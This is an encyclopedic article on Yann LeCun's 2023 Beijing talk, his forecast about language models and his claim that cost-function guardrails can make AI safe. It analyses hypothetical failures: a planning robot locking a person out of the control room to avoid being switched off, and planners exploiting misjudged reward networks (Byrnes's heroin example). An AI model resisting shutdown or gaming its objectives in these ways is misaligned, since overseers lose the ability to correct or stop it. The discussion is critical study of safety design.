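# Yann LeCun's 2023 BAAI Conference talk and the dispute over AI risk and open models

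## The conference, the talk and the press reports

On 9 June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, spoke by video link at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). He said that the programs behind ChatGPT had no long-term future, and described another kind of machine that would plan its actions to meet goals set by people. Answering questions afterwards, he said that engineers could make such machines safe and that it was premature to claim otherwise. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had campaigned for a pause in AI development, spoke next from the stage and disputed parts of what LeCun had said.

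The disagreement drew notice because LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the training of layered neural networks that underlies current AI. By June 2023 Hinton and Bengio had both said publicly that they feared what the field might produce, but LeCun had not. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that LeCun, now Meta's former AI chief, still calls talk of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive".

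A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Autoregressive language models, such as ChatGPT, write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, predicting each from those before it. A world model is the part of a system that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

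### The spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and author of a standard AI textbook. LeCun objected in a public conversation with Andrew Ng, a fellow AI researcher, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

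Hinton then resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a much shorter statement. Its signatories held that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun did not sign, and ten days later he addressed the Beijing conference, where the programme also included Altman, Hinton and Russell.

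### The programme in Beijing

BAAI is a non-profit laboratory backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. Its conference, then in its fifth year, was nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television show that much of China watches at the lunar new year. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in 2023, and that a deputy science minister and a deputy mayor spoke at the opening. It gives the dates as 9 to 11 June, but Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* says the conference closed on the 10th, which fits other accounts of a Friday and Saturday event.

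LeCun spoke on the Friday. Interconnected's *China's underestimated AI convening power* reports that Huang Tiejun, the head of BAAI, told the hall that LeCun was calling live from France, where it was four in the morning, although the organisers had offered to let him record the lecture. The audience cheered. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua University professor and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, then questioned him. Tegmark followed in person with a talk titled "Keep AI under control", and Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu, questioned Tegmark.

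Most of the warnings about AI came on the Saturday, in a separate full-day forum on safety and alignment. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, co-hosted the forum and gave its own account of it in *AI Safety in China #1*. Altman opened the forum by video. Russell held a dialogue with Andrew Yao, a Turing laureate at Tsinghua, and Hinton spoke on the difficulty of controlling machines more intelligent than people.

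LeCun and his critics did not argue face to face in Beijing. Tegmark responded after LeCun's lecture had ended, and Hinton and Russell spoke a day later in a different session. LeCun and Tegmark debated directly on 22 June in Toronto, at the Munk Debate, part of a public debating series. Rudyard Griffiths, who interviewed the four debaters beforehand, gives the resolution as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

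### The lecture and its transcript

LeCun had already given a lecture under the same title, *Towards Machines That Can Learn, Reason and Plan* (2023), at Harvard on 23 May, so he did not write the BAAI talk for this dispute. The Harvard abstract included his criticism of autoregressive language models and his proposal for a system built around a world model. He gave the lecture again remotely on 21 July at a physics meeting. The programme, in MIT's *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023), also lists Tegmark.

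LeCun's talk to the Beijing conference was nearly all technical. He covered, in order, the faults of current machine learning, how quickly infants learn about gravity and solid objects, his proposed architecture, and, at greatest length, methods for training a network to predict video and images without predicting every pixel. He called this last part "really kind of the core of the talk". He discussed safety briefly in the middle, saying that some of the system's cost functions (formulas or networks that score a predicted outcome, with lower scores being better) could act as guardrails. He mentioned machine takeover once, in the last sentence before he thanked the audience, when he said that with well-designed cost functions such systems "won't want to take over the world".

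LeCun's other remarks about danger came in reply to four questions from Zhu Jun. The first was about the errors of generative models, and LeCun forecast in reply that people would abandon autoregressive language models within five years. In the second, Zhu worried that the part of the design meant to keep the machine safe might not work as specified. The third was about symbolic logic. In the fourth, Zhu noted that Tegmark was the next speaker and asked LeCun to preview the Toronto debate. LeCun first mentioned existential risk by name in his answer to this question. He said his side would not claim that there was no risk, but would argue that careful engineering could reduce or remove the risks. He compared asking about the risks now to asking an engineer in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented.

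These words come from a live transcript that the technology site PingWest published the same day, under the title *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) ("Turing laureate Yann LeCun shares his views on the future of AI at the BAAI conference"). A real-time captioning service produced the transcript, which is labelled at the top as a rough draft that may not be verbatim. It contains errors, such as "Chet, JVT, and JVT4" for ChatGPT and GPT-4. At one point LeCun appears to say that researchers should minimise reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because it is "extremely efficient", but his argument and his earlier remark about its "insane amount of trials" only make sense if he said "inefficient".

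Two of the slips concern the dispute itself. In his answer about the debate, LeCun appears to recommend "designing those objectives that minimize the inference time", which would mean making the system faster. The rest of the lecture makes clear that he meant objectives that the system minimises at inference time, when the trained system is in use. In Tegmark's talk, after describing the extinction statement, he seems to say "you can see here that Yann LeCun among the Turing award winners". Some words are missing, and the sentence could be read as a claim that LeCun had signed. The next sentence attributes the fear of extinction only to Hinton and Bengio.

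The record also has gaps. LeCun's video call dropped while he was explaining how a network learns to fill in missing words, and he resumed the explanation when he returned. The screen froze again as Zhu was describing what might go wrong with the safety component, so the record includes LeCun's answer but only part of the question.

At the end of his session, Tegmark said that LeCun had been teasing him: "He called me a doomer." The word does not appear in LeCun's part of the transcript, where the closest phrase is "some of my colleagues who are more negative about the future". LeCun may have used the word during the freeze or on another occasion, or Tegmark may have been paraphrasing, so "doomer" cannot safely be quoted as LeCun's word in Beijing. Tegmark replied good-humouredly that he was more optimistic than LeCun about people's ability to understand future AI systems.

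### What the press reported

Most Western news coverage of the conference focused on Altman, who was on a world tour to promote AI governance and whose ChatGPT was not available in China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) opened with the appeal in its headline and did not mention LeCun. Caixin (2023), a Chinese business publication, reran the story in English under the same headline. The *Wall Street Journal* also led with Altman, judging by the summary in ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, which lists LeCun among the speakers.

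The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* focused on risk in *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), which began with leading scientists' concerns about uncontrolled AI and then quoted Altman and Tegmark at length. The article named LeCun once, beside Hinton, without giving his opinion, so a reader who had never heard of him would have assumed he shared those concerns. China Policy also described risk and ethics as a particular focus of the conference and named Russell, Tegmark and Hinton as the safety advocates there. It mentioned Meta only as one of the companies that sent researchers.

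Synced, which covers AI research, published the fullest press account of the talk. It gave LeCun his own section, quoted him at length on the weaknesses of current systems, gave a fair outline of his alternative, and ended as he had, on machines that people could control. But it left out the questions after the lecture, so the five-year forecast, the turbojet analogy and the preview of the debate are missing from its account as well as the thinner ones.

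In a small sample, Chinese-language coverage followed a similar pattern. PingWest put a Chinese summary, labelled as produced by ChatGPT, above its English transcript. The summary covers learning, reasoning and planning, but not safety or the predicted end of language models. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reported the safety forum instead.

### Paris, four days later

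LeCun's views on risk reached a wide public through reports from Paris, where Meta showed its research to journalists on Tuesday 13 June. Reports from that week quote him calling an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", a phrase that has since been associated with him. Taylor places the remark at a Paris press event on that Tuesday. Kahn (2023), who attended Meta's event, quotes him in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* as saying "just preposterous" about the idea that people might accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes before anyone notices. Neither phrase is in the Beijing transcript.

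Reports soon differed on the setting of the remarks. Digital Trends linked them to an interview with the BBC, while AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), an extract from an ABC News story, credits the phrase to *MIT Technology Review*. Several outlets may have heard him that week and each credited its own interview. None of these reports places the phrase in Beijing, but the two appearances are easy to confuse because they were four days apart and LeCun used some of the same material in both.

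| Remark | Beijing, 9 June | Paris, 13 June |
|---|---|---|
| People will soon abandon autoregressive language models | Yes, "certainly within 5 years" | Yes, within a few years in Kahn's paraphrase |
| Nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe | Yes | Yes |
| The takeover scenario is "preposterous" | No | Yes |
| AI will run in a data centre with an off switch | No | Yes |
| Companies support licensing in order to hold back open-source rivals | No | Yes |
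| It would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key" | No | Yes |

The two gaps in the transcript are unlikely to explain the entries marked "No". One is in an explanation of word prediction and the other is in a question about cost functions, where a digression on licensing would be unlikely. The last two remarks matter most to what people later thought LeCun had told a Chinese audience, because they begin an argument for open AI models and against the regulation then under discussion. The closest he came to that argument in Beijing was to mention, while listing language models, that Meta's LLaMA "is open source".

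## The forecast that language models would be abandoned

LeCun told Zhu Jun that "certainly within 5 years" nobody "in their right mind" would be using autoregressive language models. Five years from the day of the talk is 9 June 2028. He said the models' faults came from writing text one token after another and could not be fixed while keeping that method. In the lecture he had praised the models as "amazingly good" aids for writing and programming, though poor sources of fact. His forecast that people would stop using them is bolder than his more familiar claim that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

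### The compounding-error argument

LeCun asked his audience to picture all possible answers to a question as paths through a branching tree, with each token choosing a branch. The correct answers occupy a small part of the tree. Suppose that every new token has the same chance, e, of taking the text out of that part, that these chances are independent, and that the text can never get back in. One token then stays among the correct answers with probability 1 − e, two tokens with probability (1 − e)^2, and an answer of n tokens with probability

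P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

For any fixed e above zero, the probability that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If e is 0.001, or one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun said the only remedy within the existing design was to make e as small as possible, and he concluded that researchers had to redesign the system.

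The arithmetic is sound, so the conclusion depends on its assumptions. LeCun said openly that he was assuming errors are independent, but this is doubtful because errors probably cluster in hard questions. If one question in ten has an error rate of 0.01 per token and the rest have none, the average is still 0.001, but about 90% of 1,000-token answers are now correct.

LeCun's conclusion depends more on the assumption that no error can be undone, which he did not state. A language model cannot delete a token, but it can write further tokens that correct an earlier mistake. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.00001 per token, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about 99% of the time. The chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, returning to 37% at 100,000 tokens, but the model can write answers a hundred times longer than it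 could without corrections at the same reliability. Keeping models reliable in practice depends on reducing lasting errors as fast as tasks get longer, and nobody can tell from the formula whether developers can do that.

Checks from outside the model weaken one possible defense of LeCun's argument, that a model prone to mistakes will also be poor at spotting them. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems that write many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun adds that for computer programs and mathematical proofs, a developer can run and check the output. If a single attempt succeeds 37% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one success about 99% of the time, and a good checker will find it.

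### Computation and experience

LeCun also based his forecast on the argument that current systems perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output, so they react quickly instead of reasoning. In a language model this limit applies to each token, so the network does roughly the same amount of work whether the next word is obvious or hard to predict. This is a serious handicap for a model that must answer at once, but it matters less for one that writes out its working first, because each token it writes adds another pass through the network, and later tokens can build on the result.

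He also said that models trained only on text have "no knowledge of the underlying reality" and so cannot acquire much of human knowledge. He contrasted them with babies, who learn by watching. When a toy car is pushed off a platform and seems to float, five-month-olds show no surprise, but ten-month-olds stare, because by then they expect objects to fall. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while engineers trying to build self-driving cars still needed detailed maps and special sensors. A ten-year-old can learn in minutes to clear a table and fill a dishwasher, but no household robot could do it.

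These comparisons are good evidence that machines lack something in how they learn physical skills, but weaker evidence that people will stop using language models, since most users want help with text and code rather than physical tasks.

LeCun had borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and had said that current AI manages only System 1. But Zhang Yaqin, who had worked on self-driving cars, thought that System 1 was the hardest part, because people cannot explain their own instincts. When he questioned Tegmark, he gave the example of a practised driver, who relies on muscle memory. He thought that AI could achieve System 2 in the foreseeable future.

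Later events have fitted Zhang's order better, and LeCun's recent remarks come close to it. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world had not, according to a Korean report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) ("'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: next-generation AI must understand the real world"). He granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, and again used the example of the teenage driver to show what they lack.

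### The Othello experiment

Tegmark told the hall that he heard many people say language models have no world model, "but I think that's not true." As evidence, he cited an experiment on Othello, a game on an 8×8 board in which players trap and flip each other's discs.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small GPT-type network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the researchers gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On unseen games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers retrained the network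 without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer of the network trained on random games, they misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The error rate of simpler, linear probes never fell below 20%.

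A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square. They then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. They tested 2,000 cases, half of them with positions that legal play could never produce. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case for the reachable positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the intervention.

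This is strong evidence against the view that a network trained to predict the next token can learn only surface statistics. It is weaker support for Tegmark's broader point. He called the network a large language model, but it was small and had never processed a sentence. In Othello the list of moves fully determines the position, whereas text, as LeCun complained, leaves out most of the physical world. Results were also worse with fewer games. In the version trained on championship play, the best probes misread 9.4% of squares. Li and colleagues left open whether their findings would apply to natural language.

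Later studies strengthened the Othello result but did not close that gap, because they still tested models on a board game. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same network, where the original linear probes had failed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

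LeCun and Tegmark were also using "world model" in different senses. LeCun meant one that a system could use to choose between actions. The Othello network tracked the board position, but nobody had trained it to pursue a goal. Someone could accept the experiment and still think language models plan badly.

The two men's views on the future of the technology were closer than the exchange suggests. Tegmark told Zhang he was "quite confident" that superintelligence would be nothing like transformers, the network design behind current language models. He expected today's models to remain in use, at best, as components of other systems, and pointed to programs that already run them in loops.

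### The proposed replacement

LeCun wanted his alternative system to learn its world model largely from video. He showed why the obvious method, training a network to predict the next frames pixel by pixel, fails. If a car is equally likely to turn left or right, a network that must produce one picture, and is penalised for the squared error in each pixel, does best by averaging the two outcomes, which produces a blur. His own group got such blurs when it tried this in 2016.

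Text does not have this problem, because a network can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. LeCun conceded this in Beijing, saying of generative models, "For text it's fine". His case against predicting pixels therefore does not support his forecast about language models, which depends on the arguments about compounding errors, computation and experience.

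His solution was the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns what the system has observed, x, into a list of numbers, Sx. Another turns what came next, y, into a second list, Sy. A predictor then estimates Sy from Sx, and training reduces the difference between the estimate and the real Sy. The predictor can also take in an action and a variable that stands for whatever x does not reveal. Because the system doesn't reconstruct the picture, the encoders can drop unpredictable details. LeCun and Manyika compare this to the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature without following individual molecules.

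The design has an easy way to cheat. If both encoders always output the same constant, every prediction is perfect and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun's preferred defence was VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation, which trains the network to minimise a sum of three terms. Leaving out the weights on each, the sum is

(prediction error) + Σ max(0, 1 − σ_j) + Σ (C_ij)^2

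Here σ_j is the standard deviation of the j-th number across a batch of examples. The middle term penalises any number that varies too little, which rules out constant outputs. The network could still satisfy this term by copying one varying number into every position. The last term prevents this by penalising C_ij, the covariance between each pair of different numbers, so each must carry information of its own. In practice, an extra network first expands the lists, and the variance and covariance terms apply to the expanded versions. LeCun said this made the original numbers more independent of one another.

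LeCun reported that VICReg, using a simple classifier on top of its learned features, scored in the mid-70s per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories. He gave "something like 81%" for I-JEPA, a newer system that predicts the representation of a whole image from a partly masked copy. He said this was similar to the results of methods that train on artificially distorted copies of each image, which I-JEPA does not need.

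Both figures measure how well a system recognises objects in still pictures, which falls far short of predicting the results of actions. The full architecture would plan at several levels of detail, but LeCun acknowledged that "no one has built it yet" and that nobody had proved it could work.

### Language models in December 2026

Three and a half years into the five-year forecast, language models do far more than they did in 2023. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

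By LeCun's Beijing formula, if lasting errors occur at a constant rate e per token, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/e tokens. If a task 27 times longer takes 27 times as many tokens, the rate of lasting errors would be about 27 times lower. This estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks over the period, but it indicates that developers have made much faster progress in preventing or repairing errors than LeCun expected.

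Part of his objection remains, because reliability over long stretches of work is much harder to reach than occasional success. By the same formula, if the error rate is constant, a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks shorter than about 23 minutes.

Checking helps most in mathematics, because a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had produced it in 88 hours. An argument that long would have almost no chance of being right if mistakes could not be corrected along the way.

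LeCun's own account leaves little doubt that the industry still depends on autoregressive language models. In April 2026 he complained that it had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that they would reach human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He could argue that systems that search among many drafts are "no longer pure LLMs", as he put it to Manyika, and that his forecast is partly coming true. But those systems still write their drafts token by token, and in Beijing he had said the faults could not be fixed "by preserving the autoregressive generation". Developers have kept that method and greatly reduced the faults. With eighteen months left, the forecast looks wrong.

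### LeCun's claims in 2026

LeCun still criticises language models, but his claims are now narrower and could all be true even if people kept using the models for decades. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU's (2026) summary of the interview. At Brown he called the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In June, Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk’s xAI a ‘failure’* quoted him as doubting that anyone would build "generalized reliable agentic systems" without world models, though he called language models useful for coding and mathematics. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said again in Paris in July that they were useful but would not lead to real intelligence.

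In May 2026 a report circulated that LeCun had made a new five-year forecast. It probably came from a podcast interview published on 15 May, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). Video Highlight's automatic summary, *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, says he predicted major advances within five years, "potentially leading to 'world domination'". The summary also mentions a joke by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that his goal was "total world domination". LeCun was apparently borrowing the joke to describe his hopes for his own approach, so the remark is poor evidence of a second deadline for language models. The podcast's own description says he expects the industry to recognise the change of paradigm by early 2027.

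His timetable for human-level AI is much more cautious. At Brown he said in five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path towards it.

LeCun now has a company to test his alternative. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, named after "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the kind of intelligence seen in animals and people. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The research has also moved from still images to video. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2, a June 2025 system that learns from video and that its developers present as a step towards planning. Tech Times also reports that May 2026 papers from LeCun's circle supported the aim of JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle.

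AMI Labs has said little about products. Its vice-president for world models told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. In the same month a rival, World Labs, released a world model of the kind LeCun had advised against. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a generative, partly autoregressive system that produces up to a minute of high-resolution video and keeps its scenes consistent in three dimensions. Such video weakens the claim that researchers must give up generating images to model the world, although it does not prove that a system can plan.

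In the May interview, according to Video Highlight, LeCun promised demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months. That would put them between May and November 2027.

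## The claim that objectives can make machines safe

At the Beijing conference, LeCun presented his alternative to language models as safer and more capable. A language model learns good behaviour during training, but it can give an answer without first checking it against a rule. LeCun's proposed system would predict the result of a plan, score that result, and search for a plan with a better score before acting. He called this objective-driven AI and said engineers could "guarantee" that its output would satisfy the safety criteria they set.

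### The planning loop

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper behind the lecture, describes a round of planning that runs roughly as follows:

1. A perception module turns sensor readings into a list of numbers, s[0], which represents the current state of the world.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the state that follows each action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
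4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the scores add up to a total, F = Σ C(s[t]).
5. The actor changes the proposed actions to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has a low-cost plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or first few, observes the world again and starts over.

LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that, in step 5, the machine can calculate how a small change in an action would change the score and adjust the plan accordingly. Developers train neural networks with the same calculation, but here it runs at inference time, while the machine is in use, and the networks stay fixed while the planned actions change. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function.

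He calls this deliberate process Mode-2. In Mode-1, a trained network called a policy maps the perceived state directly to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the world model or the costs. Mode-2 is slow, and because the machine has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes training the policy to copy plans found by Mode-2, much as a person practises a skill until it needs no thought.

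This shortcut weakens the safety claim because the system performs a practised skill without evaluating its actions first. If the policy copies a safe plan badly, or repeats it where it has become dangerous, no cost function blocks the action. Designers could keep Mode-2 running as a monitor, but the system would lose some of the speed that Mode-1 was meant to provide.

### Guardrail costs and task costs

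The cost module has a fixed part and a trainable part. In the 2022 paper, the fixed part, called the intrinsic cost, measures the machine's immediate "discomfort". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the machine and breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples. The trainable part predicts future discomfort. In his BAAI talk, LeCun described the fixed costs as safety guardrails and said that trainable ones could measure success at the task. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides (LeCun, 2024), separates the two more sharply, with a task cost that measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal and unchangeable guardrail costs that apply to every predicted state along the way.

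The 2022 paper combines the costs in a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s)

Each IC_i is a fixed cost and each TC_j is a trainable one. LeCun says the fixed costs must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But another module sets their weights, u_i and v_j, to suit the task. A guardrail has almost no effect if its weight is close to zero, so a guarantee of safety would require designers to fix the guardrail weights too.

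The costs also take s as their input, and a trained network produces s. An engineer can hard-wire a limit on a motor's force because a sensor measures force, but nobody can write a comparable rule for "this person is being deceived" without training a network to recognise deception. LeCun accepted part of this in Beijing when he said some of the safety costs might have to be trained.

### A worked example

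Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box past a worker. Its fast plan would hit the worker, and has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 100. Its slow plan goes around the worker, and has a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0. The robot picks the slow plan because its total cost is lower.

| Situation | Fast plan | Slow plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model predicts the collision and the guardrail covers it | 1 + 100 = 101 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Slow |
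| The world model does not predict the collision | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Fast |
| The fast plan does a harm that the guardrail omits | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Fast |

The last row would apply if the fast plan missed the person but left the box across the only fire exit, and nobody had written a cost for blocked exits. In both failures, the robot minimises its costs perfectly. LeCun's guarantee covers only the harms that the world model predicts and the cost functions describe.

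Uncertain predictions are another problem. If the robot predicts a 1% chance of a collision and plans for the average outcome, the fast plan has an expected cost of 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2, so the robot takes it, as it would at any risk below 2%. The 2024 slides also allow planning for the worst case, which would rule out the fast plan, but a robot that gives full weight to every conceivable accident might never move. The same slides include the claim that guardrails can make these systems "safe by construction", which is too strong while inaccurate world models and the learning of cost functions are still listed among the problems to solve.

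The design still has an advantage, because engineers could test a guardrail on its own and add a new one without retraining the rest of the machine.

### Can engineers write the right costs?

Zhu Jun raised this difficulty in his second question, which drew on an online comment about the 2022 paper. LeCun answered that designing the costs would take careful engineering but would be "fairly straightforward". Developers would have the system produce many outputs, ask people or programs to rate them, and train a network to predict the ratings. The system would then choose actions the network scored well. He compared this network to the reward models that developers already use to train language models, and called matching the costs to human values "eminently doable".

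Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give AI safe motives, had already published a detailed objection in May, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He begins with LeCun's suggestion that a robot might find human joy and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He imagines training a network to predict how people would rate video frames for joy, praise and pain. A machine could earn an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also make a film with odd textures that the network wrongly rated as great happiness.

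Such cases matter because the planner searches for low scores. If a network misjudges one plan in a million, a planner that compares ten million plans will include about ten that the network misjudges, and will choose one of them if it scores best. Tegmark's talk in Beijing included a real example. Researchers had beaten the best Go program, which played better than any human in ordinary games, by luring it into surrounding their stones while they surrounded its stones in a larger loop. One of them won more than half of his games this way without a computer's help.

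Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. Narrower guardrails, such as limits on speed or force, would avoid much of Byrnes's criticism but would also protect against much less. He thinks human brains prove kind motives are possible in principle, but says nobody knows how to build them. His argument is therefore a counterexample to the claim on LeCun's slides that all doom scenarios assume safe AI is impossible. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. It treats the problem as soluble but the original design as incomplete.

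In his slides, LeCun compares alignment to making laws, which societies already do for people and for "superhuman entities". The comparison is fair, but legislators rarely get a law right the first time. They amend it after someone finds a loophole, which works only if the resulting harm leaves society able to close it.

### Would a machine resist control?

LeCun denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In an interview published by The Hub (2023) and given before the Munk Debate, he said that people seek dominance because they evolved in a social species with a hierarchy. He added that orangutans have no such desire and that engineers would not build it into machines. Hinton partly agreed in Beijing. Synced quotes him as saying that because machines did not evolve, they may lack the competitive, aggressive goals of hominids, though he called this a "fairly small advantage".

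Russell's best-known argument is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, even without a desire for dominance. Byrnes quotes him as saying "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The warehouse robot shows how this could arise in LeCun's design. Suppose its task cost is 10 if someone switches it off before it delivers the box, and 1 if it first locks that person out of the control room. The robot will lock the door, because that gives the lower cost, unless a guardrail penalises doing so. Byrnes makes the same point about "hunger", one of LeCun's suggested intrinsic costs. A machine that must avoid a flat battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it.

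A guardrail against interfering with the off switch would help, but designers would have to define interference broadly enough to include persuasion and deceit. The argument applies only to machines that can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. That excludes a simple warehouse robot, but LeCun was proposing a route to human-level intelligence.

Tegmark made a related argument from history, telling the Beijing audience that people drove woolly mammoths and Neanderthals to extinction because humans were smarter and had different goals. He later told The Hub that such extinctions are usually a by-product, as when people cut down a rainforest for money and destroy the species that live in it. LeCun's orangutan example does not answer this argument, because loggers can destroy a species without wishing to dominate it. But the comparison is imperfect in a way that favours LeCun, because mammoths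 did not design humans or choose their goals.

### The turbojet argument

LeCun's broadest argument compared superintelligent machines to turbojets in 1930. Nobody could yet say whether such a machine would be safe, he argued, because nobody had designed one. Engineers later made jets so reliable that people cross oceans on two engines.

This is a good reply to anyone who is certain of disaster, but it applies equally to LeCun's own confidence. He told Zhu he was "pretty sure" that people would make machines of his type safe, though no one had built one. BAAI's Huang Tiejun drew a more cautious conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. Concordia AI reports that he told the safety forum people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

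Russell also compared AI with aircraft, but to make the opposite point. According to Wallstreetcn, he said engineers can explain how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air. He said nobody can explain large language models in this way, because nobody understands what happens inside them or even knows what properties they have.

Jets became safe partly because engineers studied crashes, and no crash threatened humanity. The comparison with AI therefore depends on LeCun's further claim that one badly designed objective would not let AI "escape control and take over the world". He argued to The Hub that developers would start with machines much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), and make them smarter step by step. If the machines proved dangerous, he said, people would stop, as they had stopped work on nuclear-powered cars and rockets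 in the twentieth century.

His critics in Beijing challenged each part of this. Tegmark doubted that progress would stay gradual. He said that once machines can do the work of AI developers, the next version might arrive in a week, a day or an hour instead of a year. He added that the laws of physics would allow machines about a million million million times beyond the state of the art. That leaves room for rapid improvement but doesn't show that it would happen, since experiments and new chips also take time.

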